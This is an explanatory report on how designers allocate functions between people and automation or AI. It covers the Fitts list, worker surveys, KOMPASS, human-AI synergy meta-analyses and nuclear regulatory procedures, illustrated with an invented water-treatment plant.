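Designers can avoid this problem if a machine is reliable enough to need no supervisor. On modern airliners, computers manage the engines in flight without pilot intervention, and the pilots' only real choice is to refuse to take off if something looks wrong. Regulators examine such systems especially closely before certifying them. Most automation is not that reliable, so someone has to supervise it and may take the blame for failures that nobody could have caught in time.

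### Motivation and a clear role

Operators may also not know which functions are theirs. Inagaki imagines an operator under leftover or economic allocation asking whether a function is "my" responsibility or the automation's. Neither rule gives designers a reason to make the answer obvious. He thinks comparison allocation may suit operators somewhat better, since it at least gives them work they are good at.

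Grote and colleagues object that none of the three rules aims to create meaningful jobs. Under the leftover and economic rules, they write, jobs are accidental by-products of the technical design. They argue that this also matters for performance, because people are good at solving ill-defined problems only if they have both the skill and the motivation, and the design of the job affects both. A designer who measures P_H in an interesting job therefore can't rely on that measurement for a dull one.

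Even if the costs included the employer's losses from low motivation, they would not measure what the work is worth to the person doing it, so some researchers have asked workers directly.

### What workers want to hand over

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025 about 844 computer-based tasks from their own jobs. Workers first considered how much they enjoyed each task and whether they feared losing their job. They then rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted AI to do the task completely for them. The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of tasks. Only about 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more and 6% averaged 2 or less, though averages can hide disagreement between workers.

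When workers gave a rating of 3 or higher, their most common reason was to free time for more valuable work (69%). Nearly half mentioned repetitive tasks, and a quarter mentioned stress. They were less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed (a rank correlation of −0.28) or tasks where they worried about losing their job (−0.22). Both correlations are weak, so enjoyment alone would not predict a worker's rating of a particular task. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks had a positive average rating.

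Shao and colleagues also had AI specialists rate how well AI could perform each task. The correlation between these ratings and workers' desire to have the tasks automated was only 0.17. Leftover allocation is based only on what AI can do, so it would automate many tasks that workers would rather keep and leave them with others they would gladly give up.

Workers and specialists then rated how much human involvement each task needs. Workers gave a higher rating than specialists for 47.5% of tasks, and an equal partnership was their most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Shao and colleagues interpret these ratings as what workers want, but they had asked how much collaboration each task would need to be done effectively. Some workers may just have had less confidence in AI than the specialists did. AI agents have also improved a lot since early 2025.

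The tasks machines can take may include some of the best parts of a job. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, asked 202 workers about 171 familiar tasks. Workers associated the tasks more exposed to AI with creativity, happiness and freedom, and the less exposed ones with personal contact and relationships. The researchers estimated exposure from patents, which show what inventors are working on, not what employers have automated. They also used language models to extend the ratings to 10,131 tasks, so most of those ratings did not come from workers.

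In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 uses of AI agents at work and at home. People wanted more automation when they expected to save money and when they trusted the agent, and less when they feared that a task would become less fulfilling. Many were willing to let AI do much of the work if they kept some oversight or the final say. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) cites similar results from workshops that Woodruff and colleagues held with 54 knowledge workers in seven industries. The participants often expected AI to do menial work under human review, and they worried about losing skills and dehumanization.

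People often ask for the role of reviewing a machine's work, but the monitoring experiments found that they often perform it badly. A designer who gave workers exactly what they asked for could put them in the position Woods warned about. Still, the surveys show that a task can have a value to the worker that its cost and speed don't measure.

### Designers still have to decide who does what

Defenders of the Fitts list reply that it never reduced people to machines. The human half consists largely of abilities, such as judgment and improvisation, that nobody in 1951 could describe mechanically. In the foreword to the report, Viteles even warned against relying only on a machine model of human behavior. This is a fair defense of the 1951 text, but it is weaker now that the best AI models can infer rules from examples and win unfamiliar games, because people are no longer alone in having those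 abilities. Engineers also built these models without an exact description of how people do the same things, which counts against Fitts and Reason, who had both treated the lack of such a description as the obstacle.

Lintern replied to Dekker and Woods more practically, arguing that people who give up a concrete interest in function allocation can't expect engineers to take them seriously. An engineer designing the water plant's doser has to know whether to give it a manual control and who will use it. "How do we make them get along?" is a good question about a proposed division of work, but someone has to propose the division first.

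Sheridan's compromise is to drop the ranking but keep the facts. This is difficult to take literally, because "people surpass machines at improvising" is itself a comparison. But designers can drop the rule that the better performer always gets the whole function, and still use the facts to decide how people and machines could help each other. Inagaki names the Swiss method KOMPASS as an example of this complementary strategy.

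### How KOMPASS would approach the control room

KOMPASS, which Grote and colleagues helped develop, is a method for analyzing and designing automated work. A project has four phases. The company organizes the project, and experts analyze the existing work. A design team from several disciplines then discusses its own approach, including whether its members tend to see people as a risk, a cost or a resource. The team derives requirements for the new system only after this discussion. Everyone the design affects should have a say in it.

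The team works with criteria on three levels. The questions in the last column apply them to the water-treatment plant.

| Level | Some of the criteria | A question for the water plant |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction between person and machine | Transparent processes, authority to decide, flexibility, and freedom to vary how closely the person is tied to the process | Can the operator see why the doser chose a dose, and change it? |
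| The person's task | Completeness, variety, planning, communication, chances to learn | Does the operator plan and check something, or only respond to signals? |
| The work system | Independence, workers with several skills, means to correct disturbances where they arise | Can the staff on duty deal with bad intake water themselves? |

Comparison allocation gave the dosing to the machine and left the operator with two separate tasks, watching for unusual intake water and watching the doser. A KOMPASS team might instead have the machine calculate each dose and display the readings it used. The operator would set the day's limits according to the intake water and could take over at any time. This would give the operator one connected job, from judging the water to checking the treated result.

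KOMPASS has no formula, so another team could reach a different design. None of its criteria sets a limit on workload, so this team would still have to check whether one operator can manage the job along with the alarms. Grote and colleagues are open about the values behind the method, above all the belief that people are capable of self-determination and development. They give reasons for designing work in this way but do not compare plants designed with KOMPASS to plants designed by other methods.

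One of its developers has since helped extend the approach to autonomous AI. Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans*, propose breaking a large AI system into small agents, called primitives, that people can understand and direct. Designers list all the subtasks in a job and, starting with the most detailed, rate each one as low, medium or high on how clear its purpose is, how easily people can follow its steps, and how well it forms a self-contained unit of manageable size. If a subtask falls short, they try the next level up.

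In an example from Dettling and colleagues, railway controllers have to deal with a blocked line. "Identify the trains affected at this location during this period" is a good task for AI because anyone can see what it is for and check how it works. "Select the best rerouting strategy" is a poor one because it combines several decisions and trade-offs, so the controllers would keep it. Comparison allocation would give it to AI as soon as AI chose better routes. Dettling and colleagues have not yet built or tested such a system, so nobody knows whether the controllers' better understanding would make up for any worse routes.

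### Do people and AI do better together?

In 1985, Woods proposed that the person and machine in a complementary system should perform better together than either would alone, which researchers now call synergy. A combination can easily fail this standard even if it improves on the unaided person, because the machine alone may do better.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) applied this standard to 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Both analyses measure differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the usual spread of scores. A positive g means the combination did better.

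| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems studied | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Combination compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of the two | −0.23 (95% interval −0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Results behind the comparison with the better of the two | 370 | 171 |

AI helped people, but on average the better performer alone did better than the two together. The two analyses share almost no studies, which makes their agreement more convincing. However, results varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular job. In the 2026 analysis, leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the loss to −0.20. The AI agents may also have misread some papers, and the human checks on their work were small.

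The average conceals a sharp split in the 2024 data. When people were better than AI on their own, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When AI was better on its own, adding a person made the results worse (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same procedure and equally accurate AI for three different tasks, including these two:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
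| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the machine. A rough calculation fits this explanation. It assumes that people and AI made their errors independently, and that together they failed only when both were wrong or the person chose the wrong answer of the two. On these assumptions, when only one of them was right, participants chose the right answer about 86% of the time for the birds but only about 60% of the time for the hotel reviews. If they had always sided with the AI on the reviews, they would have been right in about 69% of those cases. In the diagnosis trial described earlier, physicians with GPT-4's help also scored lower than GPT-4 alone.

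These findings partly support comparison allocation. Choosing the better performer is a sound default, and many tested combinations of people and machines do not beat it. But where people are better than the machine, the rule misses a real gain from combining them. For the bird images, it would give the whole task to people and accept 19 errors in every hundred, when people and AI together made only 10. Designers can tell which case applies only if they also test the machine alone, and most researchers don't. Of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis, only 171 came with such a test. The Swedish breast-screening trial did not include one either, so its results cannot show whether the radiologists and AI achieved synergy.

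For supporters of complementarity, the averages show that pairing a capable person with a capable machine is not enough. They are weaker evidence against what Jordan or the developers of KOMPASS had in mind, because in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. This is much like the consultant that Woods had criticized, and he had predicted that such a pair might do worse than the machine alone. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, this could easily be chance.

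The 2026 analysis gives complementarity somewhat more support. Human-machine combinations with some division of labor did better on average, relative to the better of the human or machine alone, than combinations without it. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this result as something to test in new experiments, because the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Designers who divide the work must also judge which subtasks people and machines each do better, so a complementary design still needs the kind of facts that comparison allocation uses.

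Neither analysis measured responsibility, job satisfaction or skills over the long term, so a less accurate combination of person and machine may still be the right choice. If the law requires a person to make the decision, the machine cannot be used alone, and the relevant result is that people did better with AI than without it. The person who signs off on the decision will often be working with a more accurate machine, and will need a way to judge its answers besides accepting or rejecting them.

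## Which rules do designers use, and why have they lasted?

Studies from around 1980 and from 1997 found that designers either allocated functions without a systematic method or relied on the Fitts list and its variants. One of the more careful procedures, which US nuclear regulators published in 1983, draws on all three classical rules but requires a team of specialists and hundreds of separate judgments. The simple rules have probably lasted mainly because they need far less information.

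### What designers did in practice

In 1979 and 1980 the American company BioTechnology studied how the US Department of Defense had developed its recent systems. The department's own regulations required designers to allocate functions as a step in the design. In *The Allocation of Functions in Man-Machine Systems*, Price and Pulliam report that the company found no case in which designers had done this systematically for a whole system, and they blame the lack of a recognized method. Both worked for BioTechnology, which later developed such a method, so they had some interest in finding that none existed.

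Experts from eight countries, convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), later reached a milder version of the same conclusion. In *The role of automation and humans in nuclear power plants* (1992), they wrote that plant designers did not always decide systematically what to automate, citing incident reports and reviews of designs as evidence.

According to Pulliam and colleagues, many designers did not notice that they were making an allocation decision and followed past practice. Those who did consider automation tended to automate whatever was easy to automate, including tasks that people might do better, and to leave operators with the most burdensome tasks. They often automated as much as they could afford, which is leftover allocation with a limit on cost. Pulliam and colleagues give no figures, so their account is an informed impression.

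Better figures would be hard to get, because nobody can tell from a finished plant how its designers reasoned. The drawings show that a valve is automatic, but not whether the designers thought a machine would operate it better, found automation cheaper or copied the last plant. Pulliam and colleagues add that nuclear companies usually threw away their early design documents.

In 1997 Older, Waterson and Clegg reported a survey in which practitioners who applied allocation methods said they used the Fitts list and its variants most. This is compatible with the defense study, because the survey did not cover designers who use no method. But the survey is almost thirty years old and the defense study more than forty-five, so neither can show how designers of today's AI systems allocate functions.

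### The 1983 nuclear procedure

The method that Pulliam and colleagues developed for nuclear control rooms has two parts. A small team first proposes an allocation, then tests it. The team includes design engineers and human factors specialists, and its chair, usually an engineering psychologist, makes the final decisions. For each function, the team works through these questions, slightly condensed here:

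1. Must a machine do it? The answer is yes if the conditions would harm people, if no person could respond fast enough, or if the law or a safety policy requires automation. If nobody can build a suitable machine at a reasonable cost, the team has to redefine the function or change the engineering.
2. Must a person do it? This applies if a law or labor agreement requires it, if no machine can do it, or if the function gives people basic control over the plant, such as turning it off. The team also checks that a person is able to do it.
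3. Is either the person or the machine clearly better?
4. Would it help to split the function, for example by having a machine analyze the data and a person decide?
5. Do the operators have time to spare? The company is already paying them, so they may as well take on some tasks that a machine could do equally well, provided these are neither demeaning nor too difficult.
6. Will the operators still know enough about what the plant is doing? If not, the team takes some functions back from the machines.
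7. If the function is still unallocated, which choice is cheaper, more familiar or more popular with the crew?

The team then decides what role people keep in the automated functions, such as monitoring them or overriding them in an emergency, and what automatic help people get with the manual functions.

For the third question, Pulliam and colleagues treat each function as a point on a chart. The horizontal axis shows how well a person would perform the function, and the vertical axis shows how well a machine would. They call this chart the decision space and divide it into regions.

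| Expected performance | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Only the person is good enough | Gives the function to the person |
| Only the machine is good enough | Gives the function to the machine |
| Neither is good enough | Redesigns the function, or keeps it only as a last resort |
| Both are good enough, and one is clearly better | Normally chooses the better one |
| Both are good enough, and they are close | Decides by cost, workers' preferences or experience with earlier designs |

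Strict comparison allocation has no category for ties or for functions that neither humans nor machines can perform well. Pulliam and colleagues give slow sorting of objects by size as an example of a task that both do very well. In the early days of aviation, both were bad at flying aircraft.

The axes have no numbers. Each combines many factors that Pulliam and colleagues did not think anyone could measure, so the team places each function by judgment, and another team could put it in a different region.

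The procedure uses all three classical rules. Designers give people whatever no machine can do, as under leftover allocation. They give the function to the better performer if the difference in performance is large, and can choose by cost if it is small. But none of these rules is final, and the fifth question reverses leftover allocation by having designers give people work that a machine could do.

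### The procedure in the water-treatment plant

In the invented water-treatment plant, only a person can diagnose rare faults, and the operator is clearly better than the machine at spotting odd intake water. If the team treats a gap of up to five percentage points as close, it can use cost and the operator's spare time to decide who logs the readings, adjusts the dose and answers alarms.

Diagnosing faults and checking the intake water leave 0.3 of the operator's attention free, exactly enough to adjust the dose. Adjusting it by hand costs $10,000 a year less than using the automatic doser and keeps the operator in touch with the process. The machine handles the readings and the alarms because it is cheaper for both. Economic allocation divides the tasks the same way, and the operator's workload is 1.0.

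By treating the small gap on alarms as a tie, the procedure avoids the overload that strict comparison caused.

But the team has only a proposal so far, and watching the machine that answers alarms could still overload the operator. If it does, the team should find out when it tests the proposal, and would then have to change the allocation, redesign the equipment or add staff.

### Six tests of the proposed allocation

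The team makes its first proposal quickly, spending only a few minutes on each function, and accepts its best guess. In the tests it becomes much stricter and rejects anything that is not reasonably certain to work. The tests cover:

- whether operators can perform each function, and then whether they can perform all of them together in every state of the plant
- whether the job is physically and socially tolerable, given factors such as shift length, noise and stress
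- whether the design spends sensibly on both equipment and people
- whether the planned crew is large enough and has the necessary skills and training
- whether operators get enough information to understand what the plant is doing, which Pulliam and colleagues call cognitive support
- whether operators will stay satisfied with the job

If a function fails, the team returns to an earlier step and tries again. This repetition is the main difference from the classical rules, which designers can apply once without revisiting the allocation. The combined test also deals with Inagaki's objection that designers compare people and machines on one function at a time.

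Pulliam and colleagues warn that designers may choose an allocation that requires extensive training, but that managers tend to cut training and simulators before equipment when money runs short. The plant then has machines designed for extensively trained operators but no longer plans to train them. A break-even formula for the cost test would miss this problem.

They illustrate cognitive support with a small coolant leak. An automatic controller keeps the coolant level steady by drawing on the reserves, so the operator notices nothing until an alarm sounds. The operator first responds by trying to draw more coolant from the reserves, without realizing that they are empty. The controller has worked correctly throughout, so testing the machine alone would not reveal the danger. The remedy is to give operators the right data and a reason to use it.

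There were few chances to test the procedure at first, because hardly anyone was starting new nuclear plants in the United States in 1983. Pulliam and colleagues adapted the tests for existing control rooms and demonstrated them on the ventilation system of "Grand Tower No. 2", a fictional plant based on parts of real designs. They hoped mainly that the procedure would help designers consider allocation in an orderly way, and did not expect it to solve the problem permanently.

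### What nuclear regulators require

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a guide called NUREG-0711, last revised in 2012, to review how applicants allocate functions. *Updating the Function Allocation Technical Bases and Regulatory Guidance* (2025) gives the official definition of function allocation. Unlike the classical rules, this definition allows a combination of personnel and automation.

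According to Dickerson and colleagues, the guide's treatment of allocation is still based mainly on a literature review from the early 1980s, a companion to the 1983 procedure. They also cite a 2022 NRC report that found the existing guidance sufficient for some aspects of adaptive automation, such as how operators detect failures, but not for judging what should trigger a change of control or how the operator's role would change.

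The IAEA experts also decided that no single formula could settle the allocation. They recommended involving human factors specialists from the start and going through several cycles of allocation and evaluation. They advised designers to automate tedious, stressful and rigidly prescribed tasks, but to check that the remaining job makes good use of people's abilities. Automatic systems should fail safely and gradually, so that nobody has to take over suddenly without recent practice.

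When the experts met, an international standard for control rooms, IEC 964, already required designers to assign functions formally but gave no method for doing so. The experts tried to supply one. They also included a typical Fitts list in an appendix, more than forty years after the original.

The newest US rule is Part 53 of the NRC's regulations, which took effect on April 29, 2026. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* explains that it is an optional route to a license for many kinds of reactor. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, applicants must provide a function allocation describing how they will assign safety functions to human action, automation, and active or passive safety features. A separate provision requires them to use function allocation in designing the plant.

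Active features need power or a signal from outside, while passive ones rely on natural forces such as gravity. Some reactors also have inherent safety characteristics, such as a nuclear reaction that slows as the reactor heats up. Designers therefore have more options than assigning a function to a person or a machine.

Dickerson and colleagues give the example of a burst tube in a steam generator. The reactor normally shuts down automatically, with the operator as a backup. The operator then closes valves to isolate the damaged generator, while naturally circulating water keeps the core cool. The Fitts list doesn't help designers decide whether to rely on natural circulation, because neither a person nor a machine is doing the work. People can still affect the cooling, for example when maintenance workers leave a valve in the wrong position.

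Part 53 may soon change. On July 1, 2026, the NRC proposed a broad revision of its reactor rules, including Part 53. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC's chairman said the commission hoped to review a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027.

### What researchers recommend

Researchers appear to have moved further from static allocation than designers have. Of the 123 sources that Dickerson and colleagues reviewed, 111 discussed how to keep people involved when they work with automation. All 111 favored dynamic over static allocation, on the grounds that it should help operators follow the situation, keep their skills, manage their workload and take back control without delays or errors.

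Most also wanted the operator to decide when control should change hands. They generally preferred a moderate level of automation, in which the machine either waits for the operator's approval before acting or gives the operator a limited time to intervene.

Such agreement is impressive, but Dickerson and colleagues recorded what researchers recommended and did not calculate how much better dynamic allocation performed. The experiments on switching gave more mixed results, and frequent or badly triggered changes caused harm. Researchers who are content with a fixed allocation may also have less reason to publish a new method.

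The search also had gaps. Dickerson and colleagues tried 64 keywords in three databases and skipped any keyword that returned more than 1,000 results. They mention function allocation itself as an example of a topic that broad. To compensate, they searched the reference lists of the papers they found, which added 44 sources. They left out research on driving because they considered it too different from running a nuclear plant. Methods in which a person and a machine share control are most common in driving research, so the review probably underrepresents them.

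Few of the papers mentioned the Fitts list by name, but many kept its division of labor. Nearly all those on keeping people involved recommended leaving decisions to people and routine work to machines. Qualitative methods outnumbered quantitative ones, but Dickerson and colleagues consider both effective, depending on the system and the stage of its design.

### Is the Fitts list a good theory?

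Fuld argued in 2000 that function allocation is a useful theory but not a practical method. Some defenders of the Fitts list accept this distinction and argue that the list should explain which functions people and machines end up with, not settle particular engineering decisions. They judge it by six criteria for scientific models, which Jacobs and Grainger proposed in 1994 and Pitt and colleagues later adapted.

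| Criterion | Case for the Fitts list |
|---|---|
| Plausibility: are its assumptions believable? | Better performance is a major reason to automate |
| Explanatory adequacy: does it fit what is known? | Its statements are consistent with each other and with the psychology of the time |
| Interpretability: can people understand it? | It consists of plain statements, without equations |
| Simplicity: is it as simple as possible? | Other methods need many more variables |
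| Descriptive adequacy: does it match existing systems? | Machines usually collect data and handle routine control, while people diagnose and plan |
| Generalizability: does it predict new cases? | It covers physical and mental work, and much of it still seemed to hold decades later |

Critics object that the list leaves out workload, motivation, learning and how functions depend on each other. Hancock and Scallen argued in 1996 that designers never know enough about a situation to describe every task in the list's terms.

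Defenders reply that every theory leaves things out. A model with enough variables can fit almost any result, so a good fit is weak evidence that the model is right. This is a reasonable defense of leaving workload out of a theory, but it does not help the operator in the water-treatment plant, who still has too much to do.

The match with existing systems is also weaker evidence than it looks. Routine work is usually the easiest to automate, so leftover allocation would produce much the same division between people and machines. Some designers had learned the list and may have followed it. If they did, the match could result from the list's influence even if the list doesn't correctly explain why machines get certain functions.

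Recent progress in AI has most weakened the claim that the list can predict new cases, because machines now outperform people at several abilities that the list assigns to humans. Designers can still choose the better performer for each task, but the list's predictions of which one that is no longer hold, and anyone who updates the list to match current machines is no longer testing the original theory.

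### Why designers keep using simple rules

Designers went on using the list as a method partly because the more elaborate methods were often unusable. Price and Pulliam reviewed several computer simulations and procedures from the 1960s and 1970s. Most either had never reached a working form or required large collections of human performance data that did not exist. Most methods also worked better for physical tasks, such as operating a control, than for the thinking that makes up most control room work.

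Later quantitative methods were often narrow in the way Parasuraman noted. In 2008 Wu and colleagues calculated how long a car should wait between messages to its driver, using a model that estimated workload from the driver's age, the car's speed and the curve of the road. A designer could not use that model to decide whether a person or a machine should answer alarms in a water-treatment plant.

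Approaches based on complementarity apply to almost any system but often leave open whether to automate a particular function. They are also hard to prove wrong, because they seldom yield predictions that an experiment could contradict.

The 1983 procedure also takes time, because the team makes several hundred decisions in each of several cycles. Pulliam and colleagues advised the chair to cut discussions short when the team could not agree, because they thought it better to decide quickly and test often than to perfect each decision. A designer without such a team, or without time for the tests, can still ask whether a machine can do the job and what it costs.

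Simple rules and informal habits can also work well when mistakes are easy to correct. Pulliam and colleagues point to the early car industry, where designers drove cars themselves and could take a new model from idea to road test in 6 to 18 months. Over about thirty years, several hundred companies tried thousands of models and arrived at a satisfactory set of controls without a formal method. A nuclear plant takes years to build, and the people who design it do not run it, so its operators discover a bad allocation only after it has been built into the hardware.
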